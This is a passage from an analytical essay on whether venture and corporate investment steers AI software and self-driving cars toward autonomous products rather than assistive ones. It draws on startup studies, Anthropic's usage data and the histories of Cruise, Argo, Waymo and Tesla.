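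Sivulka blames vague instructions, which lead agents to call themselves repeatedly to correct their own mistakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You just hired a million bad employees*, reports that Amazon disclosed a $500 million loss in a single month from agents that achieved little, and that Ford rehired experienced engineers to work alongside AI. Sivulka, who sells agents and so has a financial interest in the claim, still thinks that well-managed agents are cheaper than people at scale.

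Gartner (2026), a research firm, predicts that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer query, which is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects AI companies to stop subsidising their prices and customers to hand over harder questions. This is a problem for Bek's advice to start with outsourced work, because companies often outsource to places where labour is cheap. A price of 99 cents saves much less when the alternative is an offshore worker who costs under $3 than when the alternative costs $15.

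Customers may be keener to pay by result when costs are unpredictable, because the seller then bears the loss if an agent runs up a huge bill. Selling finished work is therefore riskier for the seller's investors than the size of the wage bill suggests.

### Who checks the work?

A startup can sell finished work without letting its AI run unsupervised. For example, it could sell bookkeeping and employ accountants to check every page. But it would have a financial reason to get rid of the accountants. When a law firm buys a copilot, the firm pays for the time its lawyers spend checking. If a startup sells the finished contract instead, it pays for the checking itself, which reduces its margin. *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, an older article from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes humans in the loop as a burdensome cost for this reason.

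Charging by result can add to the pressure. Macha's price list shows that Intercom normally earns nothing when Fin passes a customer to a person. According to *Intercom pricing explained*, a guide by its competitor Tiny Command, Intercom can charge when the customer confirms that the answer helped or simply leaves. A customer who leaves in frustration may therefore count as a success. Sellers can soften this incentive. Intercom, for example, charges 99 cents when Fin hands a customer over as part of a set procedure.

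Bek writes that the professional who uses a copilot takes responsibility for the output. He doesn't explain who takes responsibility when the customer is a company with no lawyer or accountant. His closest answer is that routine legal documents are standardised enough for buyers to trust them without much legal expertise. Relying on standardisation may work for medical billing, where an insurer can reject a wrong code within weeks. But a flawed non-disclosure agreement can look fine until a former business partner leaks a secret years later, and by then the startup that drafted it may have closed.

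Paying by result doesn't solve this problem, because it usually puts only the seller's fee at risk. 董 reports that Cognition, which makes a coding assistant, offers business customers up to $10 million in credits if its work is worth less than they paid. That protects a customer who gets too little useful code, but not necessarily one whose systems fail because of the code. If sellers also had to pay for the damage, they would have a much stronger reason to keep a qualified person checking the work.

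## Where has the money for AI startups gone?

Bek's essay describes what one investor wants to fund. Working out what investors have funded is harder, because deal records show how much a startup raised but not whether its product needs a person's approval before it acts. Researchers have had to infer that from company descriptions, patents and how customers use the products.

### Do startups target work that people want to keep?

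Shao and colleagues, who devised the Human Agency Scale, asked their 1,500 workers to rate from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do each of their tasks completely. They also asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do the same 844 tasks. Crossing the two ratings sorts the tasks into four groups:

| Share of the 844 tasks | AI can already do it | AI cannot yet do it |
|---|---|---|
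| Workers want AI to do it | 43.1% | 12.7% |
| Workers would rather it did not | 31.6% | 12.6% |

They then took the 5,156 companies that the startup accelerator Y Combinator listed on its website in April 2025. A language model picked out the 1,723 that worked on AI and matched each one to tasks in the survey. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the bottom row, on tasks that workers would rather keep. Shao and colleagues present this as a serious mismatch between investment and what workers want.

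The 41.0% is slightly lower than if startups had picked tasks at random, because the bottom row holds 44.2% of all tasks. On average, a task in the top row attracted about 14% more matches than one in the bottom row, but Shao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of startups per task across the four groups. Startups seem to pay little attention to what workers want, which is a much weaker criticism than saying they seek out the work people value.

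The mix of startups has also barely changed. Y Combinator funded far more AI startups in recent years than in 2006, but the number matched to each of the four groups grew roughly in parallel. If investors had become keener on unwanted automation, the number of startups building it should have grown faster than the rest. This is weak evidence about the early years, though, because Shao and colleagues applied ratings from 2025 to companies founded up to two decades before.

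Workers were open to automating many tasks, giving 46.1% of them an average rating above the midpoint even though the survey first made them think about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. (The top row of the table adds up to 55.8%, so the sorting seems to have used a lower cutoff.) In 69% of favourable answers, workers said automation would free up time for more valuable work. Tax preparers rated having AI schedule their client appointments 5 out of 5, while editors rated having it write stories and articles 1.6.

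These ratings are noisy. After Shao and colleagues accounted for differences such as age, income and attitudes to AI, the task explained only about 5% of the remaining variation. Two people in the same job often disagreed about the same task. Among the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings, 46.2% were in the bottom row, so the comparison with 41.0% changes little.

A bigger problem is that the language model matched startups to tasks by whether the people who do a task were among the company's main intended users. A drawing tool for graphic designers would count as a match with design work, which designers don't want to hand over, even if the tool only tidied up their sketches. Bek's ideal startup, which closes the books for a company that employs no accountant, might not match accounting at all because its users aren't accountants. The 41.0% therefore reflects which professions startups sell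 to, and is very weak evidence of whether they mean to replace the people in those professions.

### Which jobs could startups replace?

Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2024), in *Follow the money*, examined replacement more directly. They gave another language model, Meta's Llama 3, descriptions of almost 1,000 of Y Combinator's AI startups and over 1,000 occupations. They used it to judge, for every pair, whether the startup's product could substitute for at least one of the occupation's essential tasks. An occupation's score depends on how many startups met this criterion.

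General office clerks scored highest, and data scientists, market research analysts and managers of computer systems were also near the top. Shao and colleagues also found that startups clustered around software and business analysis, with managers of computer systems among the five most targeted occupations. Both teams studied companies from the same accelerator, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied companies from different sources.

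Many highly educated occupations, including magistrate judges and paediatric surgeons, look exposed to AI because the technology shares the abilities they need, but they have attracted few startups. Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute this to the high stakes and the ethical objections to handing such work to a machine. Market size may also explain the result for magistrate judges, since there are too few of them to provide much of a market for a startup that sold only to them.

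If they are right about the stakes, startups already avoid some of the work where autonomy would be most dangerous. But the ranking covers only software startups, and in a preliminary version for robotics startups, many of the occupations that software startups had not targeted scored high.

The method can't show a preference for replacing people over assisting them, because Llama 3 judged only whether a product could substitute for a task. Fenoaltea and colleagues acknowledge this and stay neutral on whether AI will replace workers or complement them. Product labels don't help much either. The paper describes the product of Nowadays, a startup matched to office clerks, as a copilot for planning corporate events, yet it can contact venues, negotiate with them and handle all the administration. It assists the event planner who uses it but may take work from a clerk who used to make those calls.

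### Patents

Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, argue that automation dominates AI design as a whole. They draw on two earlier papers they co-wrote, which covered 24,758 AI patents filed over a decade. Patents that build on existing technology mostly concern predictable tasks that people do alone. More disruptive patents concern mental and unpredictable tasks that people also do alone. Hardly any patents concern work that people do together.

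They give no figure for how many patents automate and how many augment, so "dominates" is hard to assess. Much of the case rests on the kind of task involved, but people who work alone can use assistive tools too. A spelling checker, for example, helps with a task that a writer does alone and leaves the writer in charge.

Constantinides and Quercia's healthcare examples raise the same difficulty. They count software that analyses scans of the heart's arteries as automation, and software that helps plan a patient's therapy as augmentation. But a cardiologist may read the automated analysis and then decide what to do. Software that writes up a doctor's notes also takes over a task while leaving the doctor in charge of the patient. The researchers accept that the line is blurry and that automating one task can free people for harder ones. Their patents are much stronger evidence about automation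 than about autonomy.

They offer four reasons for the pattern. One is that the rewards for AI innovation favour short-term gains such as lower labour costs, which is close to the argument about investors. Another is that augmenting people is difficult. In one experiment they cite, an AI tool was at least as accurate as nearly two thirds of the radiologists but did not improve their diagnoses, because the radiologists often misused its predictions. The other two reasons are that research on human-centred design rarely reaches industry, and that the men who file most patents and receive most AI funding tend to prize efficiency and control.

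Constantinides and Quercia do not test these explanations against each other. Patents would be a poor way to test the investor explanation anyway, because large companies file them as well as startups and, as Fenoaltea and colleagues point out, software firms often don't patent their products.

### Small first rounds and enormous later ones

The two startup studies count companies without weighting them by how much money they raised. Y Combinator typically invests $500,000 in a company. At that rate, it would have invested about $860 million in the 1,723 AI companies in Shao and colleagues' sample. That is less than half of 1% of the $195.6 billion that five American companies raised in the first quarter of 2026, by PitchBook-NVCA's count. Y Combinator's companies go on to raise more from other investors, but a study that weights them equally could describe the typical AI startup accurately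 and still miss where most of the money went.

Generative AI seems to have led some venture firms to make smaller first investments than they otherwise would have. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 15,830 first funding rounds between 2020 and 2024. They compared two groups of venture firms based on their investments before the release of ChatGPT. One group had invested mostly in markets where startups employed many people to do work that generative AI can do, and the other in markets where such work was less common.

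After ChatGPT's release, the average first investment by the more exposed firms fell by about 12% relative to the others, while the number of their investments rose by 7% to 8%. The total they invested did not change significantly. Gupta and colleagues think that startups now need fewer employees to test an idea, so a venture firm can back more ideas with the same money. Othman's simulations favoured roughly this strategy of owning many startups in the hope of catching the rare huge winner.

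This finding is compatible with the figures for 2026, when the five largest fundraisers of the first quarter took 47% of all the money American startups raised in the first half of the year. Gupta and colleagues looked only at first rounds, and their data end in 2024. They also measured a difference between two groups of venture firms, so rounds could have grown for both groups. Investors can make many small bets on new companies and a few very large ones on established companies.

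The very large investments matter more to the argument about autonomy because they account for most of the money. A small number of boards and founders therefore decide how that money is spent, and we can infer little about their plans from the habits of a typical Y Combinator startup.

### Assistive products that attracted large sums

Assistive products have been able to raise money, which suggests that investors will pay for more than autonomy. The clearest evidence is SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor, which began as a programmer's editor, for $60 billion. That is about 17 times what Salesforce agreed to pay for Fin, a customer-service agent, and 24 times the value of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots. Waymo is worth about twice as much as Cursor, but it is much older and is backed by Alphabet.

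The price is less clear evidence of what SpaceX wanted. SpaceX could have been paying for the agents Cursor had since added, the customers who came for the editor, or both. Like Cursor, Harvey, the legal AI company that Bek describes as moving toward autopilot, won its customers with an assistive product before adding more autonomy. Investors may have pushed for the change, but the underlying models also improved a great deal over the same years, which would have made agents more attractive whoever owned the company.

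The largest sums have gone to companies whose products can either assist people or work autonomously. Investors bought about $120 billion of Anthropic's shares in and alongside its November 2026 listing. Claude can explain a contract clause to a lawyer or work unsupervised for hours, depending on which product the customer opens and what they ask for. Looking at how people use it helps show what kind of AI this money supports.

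### How people use Claude

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, made the first attempt to measure this, in a study by Anthropic that became the first edition of its Economic Index. They analysed over four million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, from December 2024 and January 2025. An AI system sorted the conversations into five types. Two of them counted as automation:

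- Directive: the user hands over a task with little further involvement, as in "translate this document".
- Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and keeps sending back corrections.

In the other three, which counted as augmentation, the user works on something with Claude, asks it to check work, or asks it to explain things. By this measure, 57% of use was augmentation and 43% automation. Handa and colleagues left out business customers, including those who build Claude into their own software through its API.

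Leaving those customers out made a big difference. When a later edition of the index, from 2025, included some of them for the first time, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through the API was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Companies that connect Claude to their own systems, such as billing, usually don't intend for anyone to chat with it.

Since then, augmentation's share on Claude.ai has hardly changed. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts it at 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. But *Learning curves*, Anthropic's March 2026 report, found that coding tasks were moving from the chat service to the API, where workflows are more automated (Anthropic, 2026). If people take the work they most want to delegate to another product, the remaining conversations will look collaborative even if people are delegating more overall.

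The same edition shows automation falling sharply in the API. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may not mean that businesses took work back from AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for a large share of API traffic, and it breaks one programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks.

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) found a far higher share of augmentation in Anthropic's data, 78.7%. Their figure includes feedback loops, 32.5% of the total, which Anthropic counts as automation. Without them, it falls to 46.2%. They also counted patterns across 3,364 tasks instead of individual conversations, so a task that few people bring to Claude may count as much as a common one.

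| Source | What it covers | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | Claude.ai, December 2024 to January 2025 | 57% |
| Anthropic | Business use of the API, 2025 | at most 23% |
| PPC Land | Claude.ai, November 2025 | 52% |
| PPC Land | Claude.ai, February 2026 | 53% |
| Jadhav and Danve | 3,364 tasks, feedback loops as augmentation | 78.7% |
| Jadhav and Danve | The same tasks, feedback loops as automation | 46.2% |

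Neither way of counting feedback loops is obviously wrong. Someone who asks for an email and then for a more casual version has delegated the writing but is still supervising it. By the definitions used here, the task is automated but the AI has fairly low autonomy, and a single percentage cannot show both.

In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) measured autonomy separately, by rating how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back and forth in chat or Cowork, compared with a single request from a person in Claude Code.

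Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Among conversations that used the mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers can choose how autonomous a system is, whatever its abilities. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who want to delegate may pick Claude Code for that reason.

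### Can anyone separate investors from technology and demand?

None of these studies isolates the effect of investors. The two startup studies cover only companies funded by Y Combinator, so they can't show what similar companies would have built with other investors. The patent data combine all kinds of owners. The usage figures come from one company, whose chat service and coding agent have the same investors, so investors can't account for the difference in autonomy between the two products.

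Demand clearly plays some part. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half wanted some version of meaningful work done together with AI, and just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Shao and colleagues heard largely the same wishes from workers a year earlier. People don't always want to delegate more as they gain experience, either. According to the March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a single instruction, though users who stay that long may be unusual to begin with.

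Gupta and colleagues come closest to testing investors' influence. They followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021 and estimated how staffing changed after ChatGPT's release, depending on how much of a startup's work generative AI can do. A startup where AI could do all the work would have cut its staff by about 7.5%, and a typical one by about 3%. Startups with more of this work also became more likely to raise venture capital.

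The exposed startups also produced more code and were more likely to have high sales, so investors may have been rewarding them for that rather than for replacing people. Gupta and colleagues found no evidence that startups that already had venture money made deeper cuts than the rest.

The founders' background mattered much more. At fully exposed startups, the estimated cut was about 19% where a founder had a computer science degree, 14% where a founder had coding experience, and 3% to 5% where founders had no technical background. People who can program may have found it easier to use the tools. The pattern also fits Acemoglu and colleagues' suspicion that computer scientists' beliefs push technology toward replacing people, regardless of who funds it.

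Even this test concerns how startups used AI in their own offices, and a company can cut its own staff while selling a product that keeps its customers' staff in charge. A direct test would compare similar startups with and without venture money, preferably where funding was decided almost by chance, and record how often their products acted without a person's approval.

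## What happened when investors bet on driverless cars?

Self-driving cars come closer to a direct test of investor influence than software startups do, because several companies gained or lost an investor while their engineers were still working on the same problem. The SAE levels of driving automation also make it fairly easy to see whether a product became more or less autonomous afterwards.

### Cruise drops its kit

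Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, started Cruise in 2013. He recalls in Spark Capital's *A Driverless Car and a World-Changing Idea* that he didn't want to compete with Google on a driverless car, so he looked for the simplest product people would pay for. He chose a kit of cameras, radar and a computer that would be added to an existing car. IEEE Spectrum reported that the kit would keep recent Audis in their lane on highways and away from the car in front, for $10,000 including installation. Today this would be called driver assistance, and Vogt compares it with Tesla's Autopilot.

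Vogt saw the assistive kit as a first step toward fully driverless cars, and he has said that he planned to use its profits to fund research into them.

Cruise never launched the kit. It raised $4.3 million after a demonstration to investors in March 2014, according to Griffith (2016), in *Driven in the Valley*, and in 2015 it switched to software for fully autonomous cars. Griffith attributes the switch to the need to customise the kit for hundreds of makes and models. Vogt adds that ride-hailing companies were losing money on their rides, and that a driverless fleet could cover its costs even if each car was expensive. He has also said that investors were interested enough for Cruise to abandon the highway product and go straight to driverless cars.

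Critics of venture capital would expect that last reason. Once investors were willing to pay for the research, Cruise no longer needed customers to pay for it. But the kit looked like a poor business no matter who owned the company, and Vogt had been keen on driverless cars since he entered a government-sponsored race for them as a student. Investors seem to have let him skip a step he had planned, which is a weaker influence than persuading him to change his goal.

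Autonomy also helped Cruise find a buyer. General Motors (GM) had been sending scouts to Cruise, and Vogt says they became very interested once they heard that it had moved to Level 4. GM first offered to invest. Vogt declined because he thought other car makers would stop talking to a startup tied to GM, and GM then offered to buy the company.

GM's 2016 purchase of a company with 40 employees and no product on sale is usually described as a $1 billion deal. Griffith divides the price into $300 million in cash, $300 million in GM shares, and a remainder that depended on keeping key employees and reaching technical milestones. GM's finance chief, quoted by Fortune (2016), said some of the awards also depended on commercial milestones. The Washington Times (2023) gives the price as $581 million, which seems to leave out the conditional part.

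### SoftBank pays for a launch

In May 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, and GM added $1.1 billion. According to General Motors' *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (2018), SoftBank would pay $900 million at once and the other $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment", if regulators approved. So 60% of SoftBank's money depended on a launch, which GM expected in 2019.

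The deal valued Cruise at $11.5 billion and gave SoftBank a 19.6% stake. That share of $11.5 billion is $2.25 billion, SoftBank's full commitment, so the valuation included money that SoftBank had not yet paid.

Venture capitalists normally pay in stages, but SoftBank made $1.35 billion of its funding for Cruise conditional on autonomy. Doubling the safety of GM's driver assistance would not have brought Cruise any closer to that money.

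SoftBank was also supposed to be patient. Neither it nor GM could try to cash out for seven years, according to Fortune (2018), but SoftBank left after less than four. According to *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022), Cruise met the launch condition in February 2022, when it began running cars with nobody inside to take over. The next month GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and took on SoftBank's promise to pay the $1.35 billion.

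If SoftBank invested only the first $900 million, it got back 2.3 times its money, a return of about 25% a year. That is a good return on a company that had barely started to charge for rides. A venture investor can make money on an autonomous product that never becomes a profitable business, as long as someone else still believes in it when the investor wants to sell.

Meanwhile, GM and Cruise's managers had disagreed about Cruise's purpose. Hetzner writes that Dan Ammann, Cruise's chief executive, was believed to be working toward a stock market listing. Mary Barra, who runs GM, wanted Cruise to help with driver assistance in GM's cars, including Ultra Cruise, planned for 2023. Ammann lost his job in December 2021. Cruise kept working on robotaxis, and its new management talked of $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade.

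Not all car makers' shareholders wanted driver assistance, however. According to Fortune (2024), investors had been rewarding Tesla while older car makers fell behind, and Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, was an important part of its plan to catch up. Such a subsidiary could impress investors years before it carried a paying passenger.

### Ford gives up on Argo AI

Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo AI in late 2016 after working on self-driving projects at Google and Uber, respectively. Ford committed $1 billion to it in 2017 and, according to Just Auto, expected to bring Level 4 self-driving broadly to market by 2021. Volkswagen joined in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, valued at $1.6 billion (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). The two car makers held equal stakes, and Argo was considering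 a stock market listing in 2021.

Ford announced in October 2022 that it was closing Argo, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, the chief executive, explained the decision in Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). He told analysts that by one estimate the industry had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4, and that nobody had found a way to make a profit from it at scale.

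Ford could have afforded to keep developing Level 4 cars. John Lawler, its finance chief, said the company had $32 billion in cash and was not short of capital. But he expected Level 4 to take more than five years to become a meaningful business, while spending the same money on driver assistance could reach many more customers almost immediately and bring in subscription-like revenue.

Farley thought the technology was only part of the expense. A robotaxi company also had to pay for depots, detailed maps and cars. It needed a second fleet with human drivers too, because driverless cars could not yet handle all weather. Ford had always expected to raise some of this money on the stock market. By late 2022 that looked much harder, and Ford had looked for other investors in Argo but found none.

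Doug Field, who led Ford's advanced technology, gave a different reason. He said he worried less about money than about how many of the world's best engineers he could get to work on a problem, and he wanted them on Ford's own system. Ford planned to bring in several hundred people from Argo. But Field's reason is hard to separate from the financial one, because the engineers were more valuable at Ford working on a product it could sell sooner.

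Ford was aiming for something between driver assistance and Level 4, though newspapers described the change as a retreat to driver assistance. Farley wanted to improve BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, and then turn it into a Level 3 system that would let drivers take their eyes off the road until the car alerted them to take over. Field pointed out that Level 4 does not have the problem of moving in and out of autonomous driving, and he called that problem a huge opportunity for Ford to design something distinctive. But those transitions are also where the handover problem arises. Ford's need for an earlier return therefore pushed it toward less autonomy, but not obviously toward a safer design.

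### How much money was there, and why did it leave?

Farley's $100 billion is a rough number. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #22* traces it to a Bloomberg article that drew on a report by the consultancy McKinsey. A Bloomberg column republished by Claims Journal (2022) that same month put the spending at about $75 billion. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* later counted $231 billion of disclosed investment in "autonomous" technology between 2010 and 2025, but that category is broad and the count covers three more years. The lowest of these estimates is still over seven times what GM spent on Cruise.

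Car makers may have supplied only a small part of the investment in driverless cars. All About Industries quotes a McKinsey partner who says 93% of all investment in new kinds of mobility since 2010 came from outside the car industry. That figure includes electric cars and ride-hailing as well as self-driving, so the share for self-driving alone could be quite different.

Outside investors turned against the industry at about the same time as Ford. A study of 14 autonomous-driving companies that had recently gone public found that they had lost 81% of their value on average (Fortune, 2022). Shares in the self-driving companies Aurora, TuSimple and Embark fell at least 80% in 2022 alone. Cruise raised money at a valuation of about $30 billion in early 2021, but the price GM paid for SoftBank's stake a year later implied a valuation of about $19 billion.

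The Claims Journal column blames rising interest rates, unproven technology and an impatient stock market. It concludes that such radical technology belonged with daring venture capitalists, not stock traders. Cruise's history doesn't fit this very well. Its best-known venture investor had sold out seven months before the column appeared, while GM, a listed company, was still funding it.

Some founders responded to the downturn by looking for easier places to run autonomous vehicles. Anthony Levandowski, an early leader of Google's project, was by then running a startup that made driverless trucks for industrial sites. He argued that the industry should focus on simpler uses for the foreseeable future. A truck that drives itself only inside a quarry still counts as Level 4. When money is scarce, developers may therefore limit where a machine works alone without putting a person back in charge.

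### GM stops paying

Cruise sped up just as Argo closed. According to ABC7 News' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale*, it started services in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days and aimed internally for ten cities by the end of 2023. After a serious crash in San Francisco that October, California suspended its permits, Cruise grounded its whole fleet, and Vogt resigned.

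In December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business, after spending about $10 billion. It moved the work into its own driver-assistance programme, which was roughly what Barra had wanted in 2021. GM said building a robotaxi business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

The Cruise case is weaker evidence about investors than Ford's decision to close Argo. Cruise had lost its permits and much of the public's trust, so any owner might have reconsidered. Argo had no comparable crisis, and Ford's managers explained their decision almost entirely by how long they would have to wait for a return.

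Unlike a robotaxi startup, Ford and GM could move engineers from Level 4 to features for cars they were already selling. Hetzner reports that most car makers had little interest in running taxi fleets and hoped to sell simpler, cheaper features to private buyers, starting with hands-free driving on highways. *Can Self-Driving Be Self-Sustaining?*, an article by the design agency Huge, suggests that Argo may have picked the wrong partners, since car makers answer to shareholders who may doubt that driverless cars will be profitable.

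### Waymo and the owner that could wait

Alphabet also answers to shareholders, but it has a much more profitable business to cover its losses while it waits for driverless cars to make money. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. At that rate, the division would take about five quarters to lose as much as GM spent on Cruise. Alphabet as a whole made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter.

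Alphabet doesn't sell cars, so it has nothing comparable to BlueCruise to fall back on. Google had given up on driver assistance by 2013 because it worried about whether drivers would stay alert. That was years before Waymo took money from outside investors, so outside investors can't have been the reason for its design. They did let Waymo keep going after most of its American rivals had stopped. By November 2023, Fortune (2023) was describing Waymo as potentially the last one standing in the United States.

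Waymo then attracted large amounts of outside money. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, when it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. By November it was providing more than 500,000 a week, according to a later Fortune report. CFi.CN's *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026) reports that Blackstone and Sequoia were in talks in December to buy about $500 million of Waymo shares from employees at a valuation of about $140 billion. Eastmoney's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026) stresses that the talks were at an early stage.

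Those talks came weeks after California barred Waymo from its freeways and the company paused freeway rides across the country. Investors seem to have treated this as a delay. They had reacted very differently to setbacks in 2022, when no company had much of a robotaxi service.

Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own part of Waymo, but Alphabet made the long-shot bet. By the time the firms added money in 2026, the investment was much safer, because Waymo had provided 15 million rides the year before. Neumann expects giant funds to invest this way.

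Waymo also took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October 2026. *Complement our equity financing with debt* (Dina, 2026) gives the reported interest rate as 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, which adds about $260 million a year to the benchmark interest. Eastmoney's *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来五倍* (2026) says Waymo wants to use the money to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Lenders gain nothing extra if Waymo becomes enormous, so they care whether it can make its payments, and this gives Waymo a new reason to fill the cars it has.

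### Tesla sells assistance and promises autonomy

Tesla makes its money from cars that people drive, but its shareholders have long bet that the cars will one day drive themselves. According to the Claims Journal column, in 2015 a Morgan Stanley analyst put a huge value on a future Tesla ride service, but there was still no sign of the service seven years later.

Nobody can read off how much of Tesla's share price depends on autonomy, because the same shares also cover cars, batteries and robots. The pay award that shareholders approved for Elon Musk in November 2025 gives a better idea of what they hope for. To earn all of it, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion, from roughly $1 trillion when the board proposed the award. Tesla must also meet a series of operating targets, four of which concern products:

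- 20 million cars delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation
- 1 million humanoid robots delivered

The other targets concern profit. Two of the four product targets are about self-driving, but only the robotaxi target clearly requires cars without drivers. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving had been a Level 2 system for years, and Fortune noted in 2023 that Musk insisted that customers supervise it at all times. If ten million people paid for software they still had to supervise, that would be a major success for driver assistance.

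Tesla therefore avoided the choice Ford faced. It could sell an assistive product while its share price reflected hopes for an autonomous one. This may be the cheapest way to finance autonomy, but it gives Tesla a reason to make its driver assistance sound more autonomous than it is.

Some newer investments have backed the same sequence. SoftBank led a $1.05 billion investment in the British startup Wayve in 2024. Wayve licenses its driving software to car makers, who can start with driver assistance and add autonomy later. SoftBank's earlier $1.35 billion had depended on removing the driver, but Wayve could earn money before doing so. Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, instead builds robotaxis with no steering wheel. Amazon pays for this work and, like Alphabet, has large profits from other businesses.

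China has both kinds of owner. The search company Baidu runs its own robotaxi service, and two specialists, Pony.ai and WeRide, listed on the American stock market in late 2024. Chinese passengers may be easier to win over. The McKinsey partner cited by All About Industries says 31% of people in China would use a robotaxi now, compared with 11% in the United States.

### Mobileye and Waymo

Mobileye, an Israeli company controlled by the chipmaker Intel, sells car makers the cameras, chips and software behind many driver-assistance systems. Comparing it with Waymo gives some idea of how investors value assistance and autonomy. Intel had reportedly hoped for a valuation of more than $50 billion when it prepared to list Mobileye on the stock market, but had cut its target to about $16 billion by October 2022.

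| | Mobileye, at its 2022 listing | Waymo, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of revenue | Driver-assistance parts sold to car makers | Rides in driverless cars |
| Value | About $16 billion | $126 billion |
| Annual sales | About $1.4 billion (2021) | At most about $1.5 billion |
| Value per dollar of sales | About $11 | At least $85 |

Waymo's sales figure is four times the latest quarterly revenue of Other Bets, which also includes other businesses, so the true ratio is probably higher than 85. Investors appear to have paid over seven times as much for a dollar of autonomous revenue as for a dollar of assistive revenue.

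Much of that gap has little to do with autonomy. The two prices were set more than three years apart, and Mobileye listed in one of the worst years for technology shares in a long time. Waymo was also growing much faster and more than tripled its rides in 2025. Its price came from a private round and reflects the views of the investors who chose to join, whereas anyone who thought Mobileye was overpriced could sell its shares.

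Cruise makes a fairer comparison, because GM bought out SoftBank's stake in the same year that Mobileye listed. The buyout valued Cruise at about $19 billion with almost no sales, while Mobileye was worth $16 billion with $1.4 billion in sales. GM may have overpaid to regain control. Still, there seems to have been a premium for autonomy in 2022, even as investors were pulling out of the industry. Mobileye was also developing robotaxis, so part of its valuation was a bet on autonomy as well.

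The premium makes sense for a reason similar to Bek's case for selling finished work. A car maker pays Mobileye for parts once per car and can use competing suppliers to bargain down the price. Waymo collects the whole fare from every ride for as long as the car lasts, and it saves the cost of a driver, which All About Industries puts at around 60% of the cost of a taxi service. But that saving doesn't guarantee a profit. The same article cites McKinsey's estimate that a robotaxi ride costs around $8 a mile today and could cost $1.32 by 2035. Waymo's investors are largely paying for a fall in costs that hasn't happened yet.

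### Which designs did the money change?

| Project | Change | How far money explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2015 | From a driver-assistance kit to Level 4 | Partly. Investors' interest let it skip the kit, but the kit was also hard to adapt to different cars |
| Ford, 2022 | From Level 4 at Argo to Levels 2 and 3 in its own cars | Mostly. Ford had the cash but wanted a faster return |
| Volkswagen, 2022 | Left Argo | Partly. Ford's exit came first, and Volkswagen kept its plan for a driverless service in Hamburg |
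| GM, 2024 | From Level 4 at Cruise to driver assistance | Partly. The crash and the lost permits also mattered |

Volkswagen also shows that one decision can reveal little about a company's direction. The month it pulled out of Argo, it announced a €2.4 billion deal with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company whose chips run driver-assistance systems. But it still wanted a driverless ride service in Hamburg, with another partner.

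Only Cruise moved toward autonomy under the influence of venture money, when it had raised just a few million dollars. Much larger investments later mostly kept companies on a course they had already chosen. When owners withdrew funding, it pushed companies back toward driver assistance. The critics' argument therefore fits early investors better than late ones, and investors in general better than car makers.

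It is also hard to show that the boom deprived drivers of assistive technology. Car makers went on selling driver assistance throughout, and GM had its own system, Super Cruise, while it was funding Cruise. If the boom did hold back assistive technology, it was probably by drawing engineers away. Argo employed more than 2,000 people in July 2022, and if Field was right that good engineers were scarcer than money, some of them could have spent the previous five years improving driver assistance in ordinary cars.

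## What did earlier investment booms do to the technologies they funded?

Ford and GM went back to driver assistance when driverless cars seemed likely to take too long to become profitable, but two car makers are too few to show how investors usually behave. Economists' studies of thousands of startups over several booms and busts suggest that investors back more unusual and riskier companies when money is plentiful, and shift to safer ones when it is scarce.

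### Startups from hot and cold markets

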